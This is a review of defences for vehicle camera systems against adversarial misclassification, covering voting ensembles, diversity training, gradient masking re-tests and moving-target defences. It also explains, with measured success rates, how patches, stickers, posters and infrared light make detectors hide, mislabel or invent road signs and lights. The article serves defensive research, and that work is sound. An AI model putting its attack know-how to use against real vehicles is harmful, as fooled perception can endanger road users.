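# Ensembles and anomaly detectors as defences against adversarial misclassification in vehicle vision

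## How a vehicle's camera system is made to misread a scene, and where a defence can act

Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use neural networks to find traffic signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles in camera images. In 2013 researchers reported that small, deliberate changes to an image can make such a network give a wrong answer. Researchers have since produced the same effect in front of real cameras with stickers, posters and projected light. An input altered for this purpose is called an adversarial example. It can make the network label an object wrongly, miss it or detect an object that is not there, all of which are misclassifications in the broad sense.

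An ensemble defence runs several networks, or one network several times, and combines or compares the outputs. An anomaly detector scores how far an image or an output departs from the normal pattern and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The usual alternative to both is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. This adds no processing time while driving, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdROD*, a paper on an ensemble defence, that the network can fit the attacks in its training set too closely and generalise poorly to new ones.

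### From the stop sign to the brake

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors, describe the usual design of a self-driving system as a chain. Sensors feed perception and localisation, these feed prediction and planning, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. Systems that use a single network to turn images into steering do not fit this scheme, and the survey leaves them out.

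The camera outputs perhaps 20 frames a second, and in each frame an object detector produces a long list of candidates. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write each candidate as a box, an objectness score (how likely it is that the box holds any object at all) and a score for every class. The objectness score times the best class score gives the confidence. The detector drops candidates below a confidence threshold, which Wu and colleagues set at 0.3, and then removes duplicates that overlap too much. At that threshold, an attacker can make a sign vanish from the detector's output by lowering its confidence to 0.29, without erasing every trace of it from the network's response.

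Sign recognition systems often work in two steps. A detector finds the sign, then a classifier assigns the cropped image one label from a fixed list. General detectors such as YOLO, a fast family used in most of the experiments, find and label objects in a single pass.

The tracker then links detections across frames and outputs a list of objects with their positions and motion. It opens a track only after an object has appeared in several consecutive frames, and closes it only after the object has been missing for several. Baidu's driving software Apollo uses four frames to open a track and six to close it, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*; the open-source system Autoware uses three and five, and one research tracker waits 40 frames before closing a track. At 20 frames a second, six frames last 0.3 seconds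 and 40 frames last two seconds. Some production cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, a design that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) call spatial memorization in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

The planner outputs a path and a speed, and the controller applies the brakes. In Wu and colleagues' simulation, the car begins to stop once its vision system detects the sign in at least three frames within a short window, two of them consecutive. The car slows to 5 km/h and then halts before the line.

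The tracker compensates for many detection errors, such as a sign missed in a single frame. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that an attack aimed only at the detector needed a success rate above 98% to disturb the tracker, which no attack of the time achieved. A hiding attack must also keep the sign out of the tracker's list until the car is too close to stop in time, which at 30 mph means within about 15 metres.

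### Adversarial examples and patches

The classical definition limits how much the attacker may change. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write the altered image as x̃ = x₀ + Δ, where x₀ is the original, and require

‖x̃ − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The budget is ε, and p determines how distance is measured. When p = ∞, no pixel value may change by more than ε. When p = 2, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, and when p = 0, it limits the number of altered pixels. Within the budget, the attacker seeks any wrong label in an untargeted attack and one particular label in a targeted attack.

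An attacker with access to the network finds the change by computing the gradient, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker increases the error. The simplest method moves every pixel one step of size ε in the direction that increases the error: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇g(x)), where g measures the error. Stronger methods take many small steps and return the image to the permitted region after each one.

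Nobody standing at the roadside can adjust every pixel in a passing car's camera. A physical attacker controls one region of the scene, and the standard model of this is the adversarial patch:

x_adv = M · A(P) + (1 − M) · x.

P is the pattern, and A places it in the picture with the right size, angle and position. M is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern replaces the original image x only inside the patch. The patch's area is limited, but no ε limits the colour changes inside it, which can be as large as the printer or projector allows. A guarantee against tiny changes over the whole image therefore does not carry over to patches. However, a defence can look for a conspicuous pattern in one place.

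The camera never records the pattern exactly as the attacker designed it. The sign grows in the frame as the car approaches, the viewing angle shifts, sun and cloud change the brightness, and printing alters the colours. A pattern that works in one exact view usually fails a few metres later. Attackers therefore optimise for the average result over many randomly simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation.

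The choice of views to average over makes a large difference. The sign's width in pixels is s = fL/D, with focal length f, real width L and distance D. Wang, Luo and colleagues derive that, at constant speed, the number of frames showing the sign at width s falls as 1/s², so a drive contains many frames with a small sign and few with a large one. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. Wu and colleagues later printed a patch made with the corrected sampling and drove towards it with an undefended detector. From 20 to 12 metres the patch had no effect, because the camera could not resolve it. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in all frames between 8 and 4 metres. Within 4 metres the rate fell to 46%, because the optimisation had included few close-ups.

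### Wrong labels, hidden objects and invented ones

A wrong-class attack makes the system give a detected object the wrong label. A hiding attack makes it miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report one that does not exist. Researchers demonstrated all three in 2025 and 2026, though some demonstrations were much more realistic than others.

Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, put a rotating display of near-infrared light in front of real traffic signs. People cannot see the light, but a camera without an infrared filter records it. With a 30 cm display on a stop sign, the classifier ResNet-50 gave a wrong label in at least 99.7% of frames at every distance from 5 to 20 metres, and a second classifier, ConvNeXt, did so in at least about 41%. On a 30 km/h sign, the same display caused wrong labels in 2% to 17% of frames at 5 metres and 77% to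 99.5% at 10 metres. With the light off, both classifiers read both signs correctly. The attack does not work in bright daylight because exposure times are too short, and the researchers tested the classifiers and detectors on their own, not as part of a car.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, conceal their patches differently, by placing them along the rim of the sign and leaving the number or symbol readable. They report success rates of up to 90%.

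*Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of a traffic-light attack on a research car driving itself on a closed site. A poster was placed below the light to make the car's vision system read red as green. This worked well against a single detector, but the car's full system was harder to fool because it combined two camera streams with a stored map and earlier frames. It filtered out lights that did not exist, and where several lights governed the same lane, the reading from the light without a poster outvoted the other. At crossings with one light, the attack failed under a clear sky and sometimes succeeded under cloud. When it succeeded, the car drove towards the red light without slowing. Nearer the light, the output flickered between red and green, and the car alternated between holding its speed and braking hard. The output settled on red too late for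 the car to stop before the line.

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes an appearing attack on a complete simulated car. Pedestrians wore shirts with a flower pattern that a detector tends to report as a stop sign. One pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, because a shirt is much smaller than a sign. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half the pattern, also failed. The pattern had to be large enough and stay in view long enough. When the two pedestrians walked along with the car, it came to a full stop in up to half of the runs.

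Zhang and colleagues make that second condition a general rule. In their scheme, an intermittent error may still enter the tracker, but one meant to mislead the prediction of other road users' motion has to persist in practically every frame and survive comparison with other sensors.

### What the attacker knows

In most of this work, the least informed attacker has no access to the car's network. He builds the pattern on a substitute network that he can inspect and hopes that it also works on the target. An attack that works on a network other than the one it was built on is said to transfer. An attacker who can submit many images to the target and read its answers has another option, but a car on the road rarely allows this. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on two detectors,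 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and tried it on a third, SSD. SSD's accuracy score on a standard set of photographs was 32% with the patch, against 57% with a plain grey patch, used for comparison because any patch covers part of the object. Wang, Xie and colleagues regard transfer as the most realistic threat to commercial systems, whose networks are secret, although most of the transferred attacks they tried on production cars had no effect.

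In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the undefended network's structure and weights and can compute gradients directly. Pavlitska and colleagues assumed such knowledge for their traffic-light posters. A white-box attacker may still not know how many frames the tracker waits or what the planner does with an uncertain answer.

The informed attacker also knows the defence and optimises against all of it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. Wu and colleagues assume their strongest attacker knows everything except the random numbers that the defence draws while the car is driving. This follows the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

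This last setting matters most for judging a defence. If testers optimise a patch against the undefended network and then try it on the defended one, they are measuring transfer, even if they call the attack white-box. The patch may rarely succeed in that test, but the defence could still fail as soon as someone includes it in the optimisation.

### Correcting the answer or rejecting the input

A defence can try to give the right answer in spite of the attack, or it can refuse to answer. Rejection means that the system outputs "no answer" in place of a label when an alarm goes off. Ensembles and anomaly detectors can each do either, at several points in the chain:

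| Where it acts | To correct | To reject |
|---|---|---|
| The image, before the network | Find the patch and cover it | Flag an image with unusual statistics |
| The network | Combine the answers of several networks | Flag a frame on which the networks disagree |
| The detections, over time | Carry a lost sign forward from its earlier track | Flag an object that does not fit the motion, the scene or another sensor |

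Ensembles occupy the middle row, and anomaly detectors occupy most of the rest. The two categories overlap, because disagreement among networks is itself an anomaly score, and a lightweight anomaly detector can trigger an ensemble that needs more computation. Wu and colleagues built one version of their defence this way. If the ensemble cannot recover the lost sign either, the system issues a warning.

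Which of these can help depends on the kind of attack. A wrong-class attack leaves a label that can be rejected. After a successful hiding attack, the detector outputs nothing at that spot, so the alarm has to come from the image itself, another network or stored information from earlier frames. If an ensemble keeps every object that any member detects, it can still find a hidden stop sign as long as one network is unaffected, but a single fooled network can also make it accept a sign that isn't there.

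A car about to enter a junction must still act when a defence rejects an input, so its planner also needs a rule for "no answer". The research car in the traffic-light experiment had such a rule, which set a light's state to "unknown" when the light vanished from the detections.

### The measures and the datasets

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked frames or trials in which the attack has its effect, which papers define differently. For a classifier, the effect is a wrong label. For detectors, Cao and colleagues give the common formula ASR = 1 − TP/TP′, where TP′ is the number of real objects and TP the number that the detector still finds correctly. A detection usually counts as correct if the predicted box and the true box have an intersection over union (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.5. Cao and colleagues object that a pedestrian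 then counts as hidden even when the detector has boxed their upper body, although a car would still brake. They count an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box at all. By this measure, their own attack reached at most 52% on unfamiliar detectors. The measure is stricter about when a person counts as hidden, but it counts an image as a success even if the detector misses only one person out of ten.

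Averaging an attack's success rate over distance can mislead even more. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested an older sticker attack on the detector YOLO v2 in nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres and found a mean attack success rate of 71.2%. But beyond 20 metres, the detector also missed the clean sign in every frame, so a sign with no stickers would have scored about 66% by the same average. When they fed the measured detection rates for this and four other attack-and-detector pairs into a simulated car travelling at 25 to 35 mph, the car never ran the stop sign. They then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances that matter for braking, and the violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70% over six combinations of attack and speed, with ten runs each. The simulation dropped detections independently at random, whereas real misses often come in long runs, which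 trackers handle worse. It may therefore slightly understate the violation rate for the older attacks.

A defence can also worsen performance on ordinary drives. The false alarm rate is the share of unattacked inputs that an anomaly detector flags. Benign accuracy is accuracy on unattacked inputs, measured as the share of correct labels for a classifier and as mean average precision (mAP) for an object detector. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, TP/(TP + FP), and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, TP/(TP + FN), where TP counts correct reports, FP false reports and FN missed objects. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the undefended small YOLO model has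 an mAP of 0.562 when boxes must overlap by at least 0.5, and 0.371 when averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Latency is the time the system takes to process one frame. Since it depends on the hardware, Wu and colleagues express it as a multiple of the undefended detector's time. That detector processes 66.9 frames a second, or about 15 milliseconds a frame, on a Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer.

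Three image datasets recur in the experiments. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) contains German signs and is used mainly to train and test classifiers. LISA contains American signs, and a set of traffic-light images has the same name. COCO contains everyday photographs with labelled boxes around objects such as people, cars, traffic lights and stop signs. It has no class for speed limits, so Kühr and colleagues could test their 30 km/h sign only on networks trained on GTSRB. A classifier that receives a cropped sign must always choose a label from its list, so this type of experiment can show that a sign is mislabelled but not that it is hidden. Testing hiding and appearing attacks requires a detector and a whole scene. Testing the effect of a tracker also requires consecutive frames, which a dataset of separate photographs does not supply.

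## Several networks voting on the same image

The simplest ensemble sends one image through several networks and combines their answers. Designers hope that a pattern that makes one network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign will not affect the others. Most of the research concerns classifiers. Combining detectors takes more work because the system has to match their bounding boxes before it can count votes.

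### From several answers to one

Under majority voting, each of T networks has one vote, and a label wins if it receives more than T/2 votes. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, add a "no output" result for images on which no label wins a majority. Weighted voting multiplies each network's vote by a weight wᵢ and picks the label with the largest total. The weights sum to 1, and networks that did better in testing get larger ones. If one network's weight is above one half, the other networks cannot change the result. This seems to have happened in Gao and colleagues' study, where the best of the three networks had a weight of 0.573. In their later tests on unattacked signs, the weighted vote and that network alone had identical results.

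Probability averaging, or soft voting, uses more of each network's output than a majority vote does. If gᵢ(c) is the probability that network i assigns to label c, and wᵢ is that network's weight, the ensemble picks the label with the largest sum Σ wᵢ · gᵢ(c). Suppose two networks assign 55% to "stop" and 45% to "80 km/h", while an attack has made the third assign 99% to "80 km/h". A majority vote gives "stop", but an equally weighted average gives "80 km/h", with 63%. Averaging can also correct a wrong majority vote if two networks only slightly favour the wrong label and the third assigns a high probability to the true one. But an attacker can often push a network's probability for the wrong label close to 100%, and averaging then gives that network more influence than it would have in a majority vote.

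A system can also use disagreement between networks as an alarm. The strictest version accepts a label only if all networks agree on it and rejects the image otherwise, so an attacker must make every network give the same wrong label. This rule also causes false alarms. If five networks each misread 2% of clean signs independently, at least one of them errs on 9.6% of signs, which triggers the alarm even with no attacker present.

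### Five networks with a shared weakness

Suppose an attack makes each of five networks report the same wrong label in 30% of cases. If the failures are independent, the majority is wrong whenever three, four or five networks fail, which has the probability

10 · 0.3³ · 0.7² + 5 · 0.3⁴ · 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163.

Voting has almost halved the error rate. All five networks agree on the wrong label in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of cases, and an alarm triggered by any disagreement would miss only these errors.

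Now suppose that 20% of the attacks exploit a weakness common to all five networks, and that the rest strike independently with a success rate of 12.5%. Each network still fails in 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.125 = 30% of cases, so tests of the networks one at a time would reveal no difference. The ensemble does much worse:

| Share of attacked images | Independent failures | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A given network is wrong | 30% | 30% |
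| The majority is wrong | 16.3% | 21.3% |
| The networks disagree and the alarm sounds | 83% | 39% |
| All five agree on the wrong label | 0.24% | 20% |

The last row is the relevant one for a car that trusts unanimous answers. About 1.4% of the unanimous answers on attacked images are wrong if the networks fail independently, compared with a third if they have the shared weakness. Adding more networks would not solve the problem. Twenty-one independent networks would bring the majority's error down to 2.6%, but with the shared weakness it can never fall below 20%. How well voting protects the car therefore depends on how often attacks transfer from one network to the others.

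*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies Rashomon sets, which are collections of models that fit the same data about equally well. It proves that in the favourable case, where models from the set fail independently, the probability that their majority fails falls exponentially with the size of the ensemble. A second theorem gives similar bounds when the correlation between any two models' failures stays below a limit ρ. That correlation is 0.58 in the shared-weakness example, so a theorem that requires weakly correlated failures gives little assurance there.

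In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) measure how far networks share vulnerabilities. They estimate how many different altered versions of one image an attacker needs to fool a given share of a pool of networks, counting a network as fooled if any version fools it. They trained three pools on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Networks in the first pool differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second also differed in training data and procedure, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. When the alterations were limited to a small size (ε = 0.05), the third pool took substantially more versions to fool than the other two, and it kept an advantage at larger limits.

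They then trained 20 networks of varied architecture on 240,000 further digits, all labelled by a single teacher network. It then took fewer attacks to fool 85% of the pool, while the success rate against individual networks hardly changed. This real experiment produced the contrast shown in the table's two columns. Digits are far simpler than road scenes, and a vote fails only if one image fools the majority, whereas this measure combines the networks fooled by several images. Still, if the result carries over, a manufacturer who trains several small in-car networks to imitate one large network would give them a common weakness that individual tests do not reveal.

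### Training networks to fail differently

Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues (2018), in *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks*, tested four simple ways to make the networks in an ensemble differ. They trained ensembles of ten small networks and averaged the networks' output probabilities. In one ensemble, only the random starting weights differed. Another combined slightly different architectures. A third used bagging, which trains each network on its own random sample of the training images, and a fourth added noise to the training images.

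On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a single network's accuracy fell from 80% to 12% under an eight-step attack. The ensemble of ten networks with different starting weights reached 84% without an attack. Its accuracy fell to 52% when the attacker used the gradient of one member and to 68% when the attacker used the average gradient of all ten. Bagging raised accuracy under the average-gradient attack to 72%.

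That order is suspicious, since an attacker who uses all ten networks should do more damage than one who uses only one. Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients pointed in different directions and interfered with one another. The attack also had only eight steps of 0.0025, which add up to exactly its budget of 0.02, so a pixel that moves the wrong way even once cannot reach the limit. A one-step attack with the average gradient and a budget of 0.03 left the ensemble with only 33% accuracy.

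Later methods reward difference during training. Adaptive Diversity Promoting (ADP), published in 2019, acts on the networks' outputs. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the quantity that training minimises as

L = Σₘ CE(fₘ(x), y) − α · H(f(x)) − β · Vol².

Here fₘ(x) is the list of probabilities from network m, f(x) is the ensemble's combined output, and CE is the cross-entropy, the standard penalty for giving the correct label y a low probability. The entropy H is larger when the combined output spreads over more labels. Vol is the volume spanned by the networks' probability vectors after removing the leading label from each and scaling the rest to length 1. This volume is zero if two networks divide the remaining probability in the same way, so the last term penalises identical runner-up labels. For a stop sign, all the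 networks should rank "stop" first, but one might rank "give way" second and another a speed limit. An attack that pushes the first network to its runner-up might then not do the same to the second.

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalise similar gradients instead. Let gₐ be the gradient of network a's loss, the measure of its error. The cosine similarity of two gradients, cos(gₐ, g_b) = gₐ · g_b / (|gₐ| |g_b|), is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The penalty, called the gradient alignment loss, is

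GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)),

with the sum running over all pairs of networks. It is a smooth substitute for the similarity of the most similar pair. Training minimises the average cross-entropy plus λ · GAL, and a larger λ buys robustness with benign accuracy. The method also needs a different activation function, because the common one, ReLU, sets many entries of the gradient to zero and leaves the penalty too little to work with.

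Geometry limits how much training can make the networks' gradients differ. Two gradients can point in opposite directions, but the pairwise cosine similarities of five cannot all be below −1/4. Suppose training does well and leaves five gradients of equal length at right angles. An attacker who knows all five networks can move the image along the sum of the gradients. Each network's loss then rises 1/√5 (45%) as fast as it would if a step of the same length targeted that network alone. If the attacker only needs to fool three networks for a majority, the figure is 1/√3 (58%). By this rough estimate, which treats the loss as linear, the attacker must change the image about twice as much as when attacking one network. That is a real gain when the attack is limited to a small ε, but it is worth much less against a patch, which has no ε limit.

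Kariyappa and Qureshi claim protection only against an attacker who lacks the ensemble's weights. Their attacker knows the architecture and the training data, trains five substitute networks, and relies on images that fool the substitutes also fooling the ensemble. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, the most effective of five attack methods reduced the accuracy of an ordinary ensemble of ResNet-20 networks to 8.6% and that of the diverse ensemble to 50%. On unaltered images, the diverse ensemble was 84.0% accurate, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary one. When they tripled ε, the diverse ensemble's accuracy under attack dropped to 11.7%.

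*Learning from Peers* (2025) summarises two further methods. DVERGE isolates each network's non-robust features, which are image details that help to predict the label but that a tiny change can alter. It aims to reduce the weaknesses that the networks share. TRS penalises gradients that are not at right angles to each other and also smooths the networks. The smoothing helps because a gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, and an attack of many steps moves beyond them. The gradient of a smooth network changes slowly, so some of the benefit of right angles at the starting point remains where the attack ends.

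*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that smoothing alone can make an ensemble less robust. Lowering each network's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes, made the networks more robust individually. But it also made them more alike, so attacks transferred between them more easily. The study's training method, LOTOS, counters this by restoring diversity.

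*DRIFT* (2025) gets its diversity from several filters, trained so that their gradients diverge. Attacks computed through one filter rarely worked through another on any of four classifiers (ε = 4/255, 40 steps), but this test covers an attacker who targets one filter at a time, which is the easy case for the defence. *CEAR* (2026) trains diverse networks and certifies a radius around an image within which the answer cannot change. Of the two ways it compares of combining the outputs, a geometric median certified more images when the networks were confident and the changes small, while fixed weights did better with larger changes and less confident networks. This kind of radius does not cover a patch. For the detectors used in driving, Wu and colleagues found that differences in the networks' weights were not enough, so they also transformed the input differently for each network.

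### Fixed ensembles on traffic signs

*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) reports an early test on road signs, now mainly of historical interest. The system first classifies the sign with Inception-V3, a standard network retrained on 18 sign types from the LISA dataset, and runs a text reader over the same image. If the reader finds known wording, such as "STOP", that contradicts the classifier, the system uses the text. If it finds no usable text, Inception-V3 classifies eight random crops of the image and a second network, ResNet-152, classifies ten. The system then chooses the most common label among these 18 predictions.

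This system labelled 99% of 1,451 test images correctly without an attack and an average of 88% under four kinds of attack. Inception-V3 alone scored 75% under a one-step attack and between 8% and 13% under the three stronger ones. Much of the gain came from the crops. Voting over eight crops with Inception-V3 alone reached 89% under one of the stronger attacks and 53% and 58% under the other two. The text reader and the second network accounted for the rest of the gain under those two attacks.

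Khan and colleagues call their attacks white-box, which they define as the attacker knowing the network, its parameters and the defence. But they computed every attack on Inception-V3 alone, without the second network, the text reader or the vote. By their own definitions, an attacker who knows the network but not the defence is grey-box. Consistent with this, raising the budget ε to 0.2 took the simpler defences close to 0% under the stronger attacks, while the hybrid system scored about the same as before. A larger change computed on Inception-V3 does more damage to that network, but it was not designed to fool the hybrid system's other components.

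The text reader would be an obvious target for an informed attacker, who would need to fool nothing else because its answer overrides the classifier's. Khan and colleagues relied on it because their attacks spread faint changes over the whole image instead of concentrating on the lettering, but a person with a sticker can target the lettering directly. Similar digits caused trouble even when the attacks did not concentrate on the lettering. Under one of the strong attacks, the system recognised only 73% of the 65 mph signs and mistook some of the others for 55 mph.

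A second study from this period, *Securing Deep Learning against Adversarial Attacks for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Pisu, Comert and colleagues, 2023), tested an ensemble on CIFAR-10 and on the similar CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The study, a university report funded by the US Department of Transportation, did not test traffic signs, so it may be less relevant than its title suggests. The design feeds features from an ordinary classifier into a generative one, which models how the images of each class arise and treats the attacker's change as one of the causes. In the report's tests, the ensemble was more accurate than the baseline networks under one-step and multi-step attacks, with no attacked images in the training set. In an April 2023 account of the project, Pisu and colleagues wrote that they had not demonstrated the method and knew of no transport agency that had adopted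 it.

Gao and colleagues returned to real signs in 2025 with three classifiers trained on GTSRB. They also asked how dangerous each error was. Reading a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h counts as severe, while confusing two warning signs may count as harmless. Half of the standard test set, 6,315 images, served for the evaluation. Under a ten-step attack with ε = 0.03, the results were:

| Classifier or voting rule | Correct labels | Severe errors |
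|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 61.7% | 338 |
| Probability averaging | 61.9% | 66 |
| Weighted averaging | 62.2% | 48 |

The voting rules hardly differed in accuracy, but the majority vote made seven times as many severe errors as weighted averaging, and nearly three times as many as the best single network. Most of this is probably because, when all three networks disagreed, the system took the answer of AlexNet, the weakest of the three, instead of rejecting the image. Weighted averaging gave AlexNet the least influence because it weighted each network by the risk its errors posed on a separate set of signs.

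Even the best rule mislabels more than a third of the signs, and the test may overstate its accuracy, because Gao and colleagues describe no attack computed on the vote itself. When they raised ε to 0.05, each single network lost another four to six percentage points, but weighted averaging stayed at 62.2%. An attack aimed at the ensemble should become more effective as ε increases, as it does against a single network. On a second dataset, of Arabic traffic signs, the majority vote scored 91.0% under the ten-step attack with ε = 0.03, slightly below the 92.1% that EfficientNetB0 scored alone.

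### Gradient masking and the failed re-tests

Robust accuracy is the share of correct labels on attacked images. A high figure can mean that few adversarial examples exist within the budget, or that the search missed them, often because of gradient masking. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) say that a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. This can happen if the network is so confident that the gradient rounds to zero, or if the defence draws new random numbers on every run, so the gradient changes direction each time. The adversarial examples still exist, and another search or an attack transferred from a different network may find them.

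Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. Three were ensembles, including ADP, whose published robust accuracy was 48.4% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.01. The team saw nothing in ADP's training objective that should mask gradients and suspected that the original attacks, with only ten steps, had stopped too early. Running the same kind of attack until it no longer improved cut the figure to 10%, and repeated runs and a second search method cut it to 0%. The original results were already suspect because ADP appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained network at ε = 0.02, by 30.4% to 27.8%.

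Another of the three ensembles did mask its gradients. Each of its networks learned to answer a different yes-or-no question about the ten classes, and the system compared the string of answers with a code word for each class. The published test showed almost 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with this budget can turn every picture into the same grey square, which no classifier can recognise, so the test's search for adversarial images must have failed. The cause was a numerically unstable calculation at the output. Once Tramèr and colleagues avoided it, accuracy at the ordinary budget of ε = 0.031 fell from 57% to under 5%. The third ensemble took a majority vote of three networks that calculate with different numerical precision, and its accuracy fell to 1.5%. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether the code-word ensemble would be harder to fool if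 it answered only when all its networks agreed with a code word, which is the strict alarm described above.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, looked more promising. It combines many predictions from a single network. The network receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, and small classifiers read a label from its intermediate layers as well as from the end. The defence adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. One or two layers with wrong answers should therefore not be able to decide the result. The defence had also passed AutoAttack, a widely used set of automated attacks, and attacks on it produced changes that people could recognise as the target class, which is often a sign of a robust network.

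Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues found severe gradient masking, caused by both the random noise and the combining rule. When they altered the classifier so that every image had an adversarial example within the permitted change, the original evaluation found only 60% of them. With an attack adapted to the defence, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures correct an error in their first version, discovered by one of the defence's developers, that allowed changes ten times too large. They are based on 100 test images per dataset and networks without adversarial training. The developers had reported higher robustness for a version with adversarial training, but had not released it.

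None of these re-tests involved a road sign or a patch, but they bear on how the traffic-sign studies tested their defences. ADP's developers attacked their whole ensemble with several methods and measured a robust accuracy of 48.4%, which a more thorough search later reduced to zero. The hybrid sign classifier was tested less thoroughly, with attacks that left out most of its defence.

### Where voting still helps

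Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues name three approaches that have held up against informed attackers: certified bounds on a network's behaviour, adversarial training and randomised smoothing, which is a form of voting. Randomised smoothing trains a network on noisy images, classifies perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new image and derives a probabilistic guarantee from the vote count. A small detector on an embedded computer needs 15 milliseconds per image, so 1,000 runs in sequence would take 15 seconds, which is too slow for a car to use the method in this form. Voting over masked copies of an image works similarly but needs far fewer runs.

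Adversarial training can be combined with an ensemble. In Kariyappa and Qureshi's transfer tests on ResNet-20 ensembles with ε = 0.03, one strong attack left 50.0% accuracy with the gradient penalty alone, 66.5% with adversarial training alone and 74.1% with both. Benign accuracy was 84.7% with both, about three points lower than with adversarial training alone. Under a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, Strauss and colleagues measured 18% accuracy for a single network with adversarial training, 36% for a bagged ensemble and 50% for the combination. Neither experiment included a strong informed attacker. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of the combined defences they examined were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training had used an attack too weak to find the remaining adversarial examples.

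The theory is on firmer ground, and it favours diversity on both sides. Let f be the prediction of a network drawn at random from some population, f̄ the average prediction and y the truth. For squared error,

average of (f − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + variance of f.

The left side is the average damage that an attacked image does to the individual networks. The first term on the right is the damage to their averaged answer. For a given amount of individual damage, the averaged answer is therefore better when the networks disagree more, which is the argument for using diverse networks as a defence.

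Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, use the same identity from the attacker's point of view. An attack transfers well if it does great damage on average to networks the attacker has never seen, so the attacker should build it on substitute networks that are both easy to fool together and different from one another. These two aims conflict, because networks that all give the same wrong answer do not disagree. Yao, Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far an attack falls short of the most transferable one, and this bound is lower when the attacker uses more substitutes. Their experiments with 54 networks support the advice. Kariyappa and Qureshi had already given their attacker five substitute networks, because attacks built on five transferred better than those built on one.

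An ensemble in a car is most useful against an attacker who has only one or two substitute networks, and an attacker can partly overcome the defence by collecting more. Obtaining the ensemble itself would help the attacker far more. A fixed ensemble has the same weights on every drive, and usually in every car with the same software, so anyone who extracts them once can test a sticker against the whole ensemble before putting it on a sign.

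## Networks generated at random while the car drives

A moving-target defence removes that advantage by replacing the networks before anyone can extract them and make a sticker that works against them. The idea comes from computer security, where a machine may keep changing its network address so that attack traffic doesn't reach it. In a car, the defence generates new networks on board from random numbers, so each car runs a different ensemble and keeps it only briefly.

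The attacker can still learn the procedure that turns random numbers into networks, since it is the same in every car. A sticker that fools most of the networks this procedure can produce would defeat the defence, even if the attacker doesn't know which network is in use. So the protection depends on how differently the generated networks respond to the same sticker.

### From overnight retraining to a new ensemble in every frame

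In *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Yan and Tan (2019) applied the idea to driver assistance. They assumed that an attacker can obtain the training data and copy the factory network from a software release or the memory of a purchased product. Their system adds random disturbances to the factory network's weights and retrains each disturbed copy while the car's computer is idle. Retraining 20 sign classifiers took 45 minutes on a Jetson AGX Xavier. On the road, the copies vote on each sign, and the system raises an alarm if they disagree.

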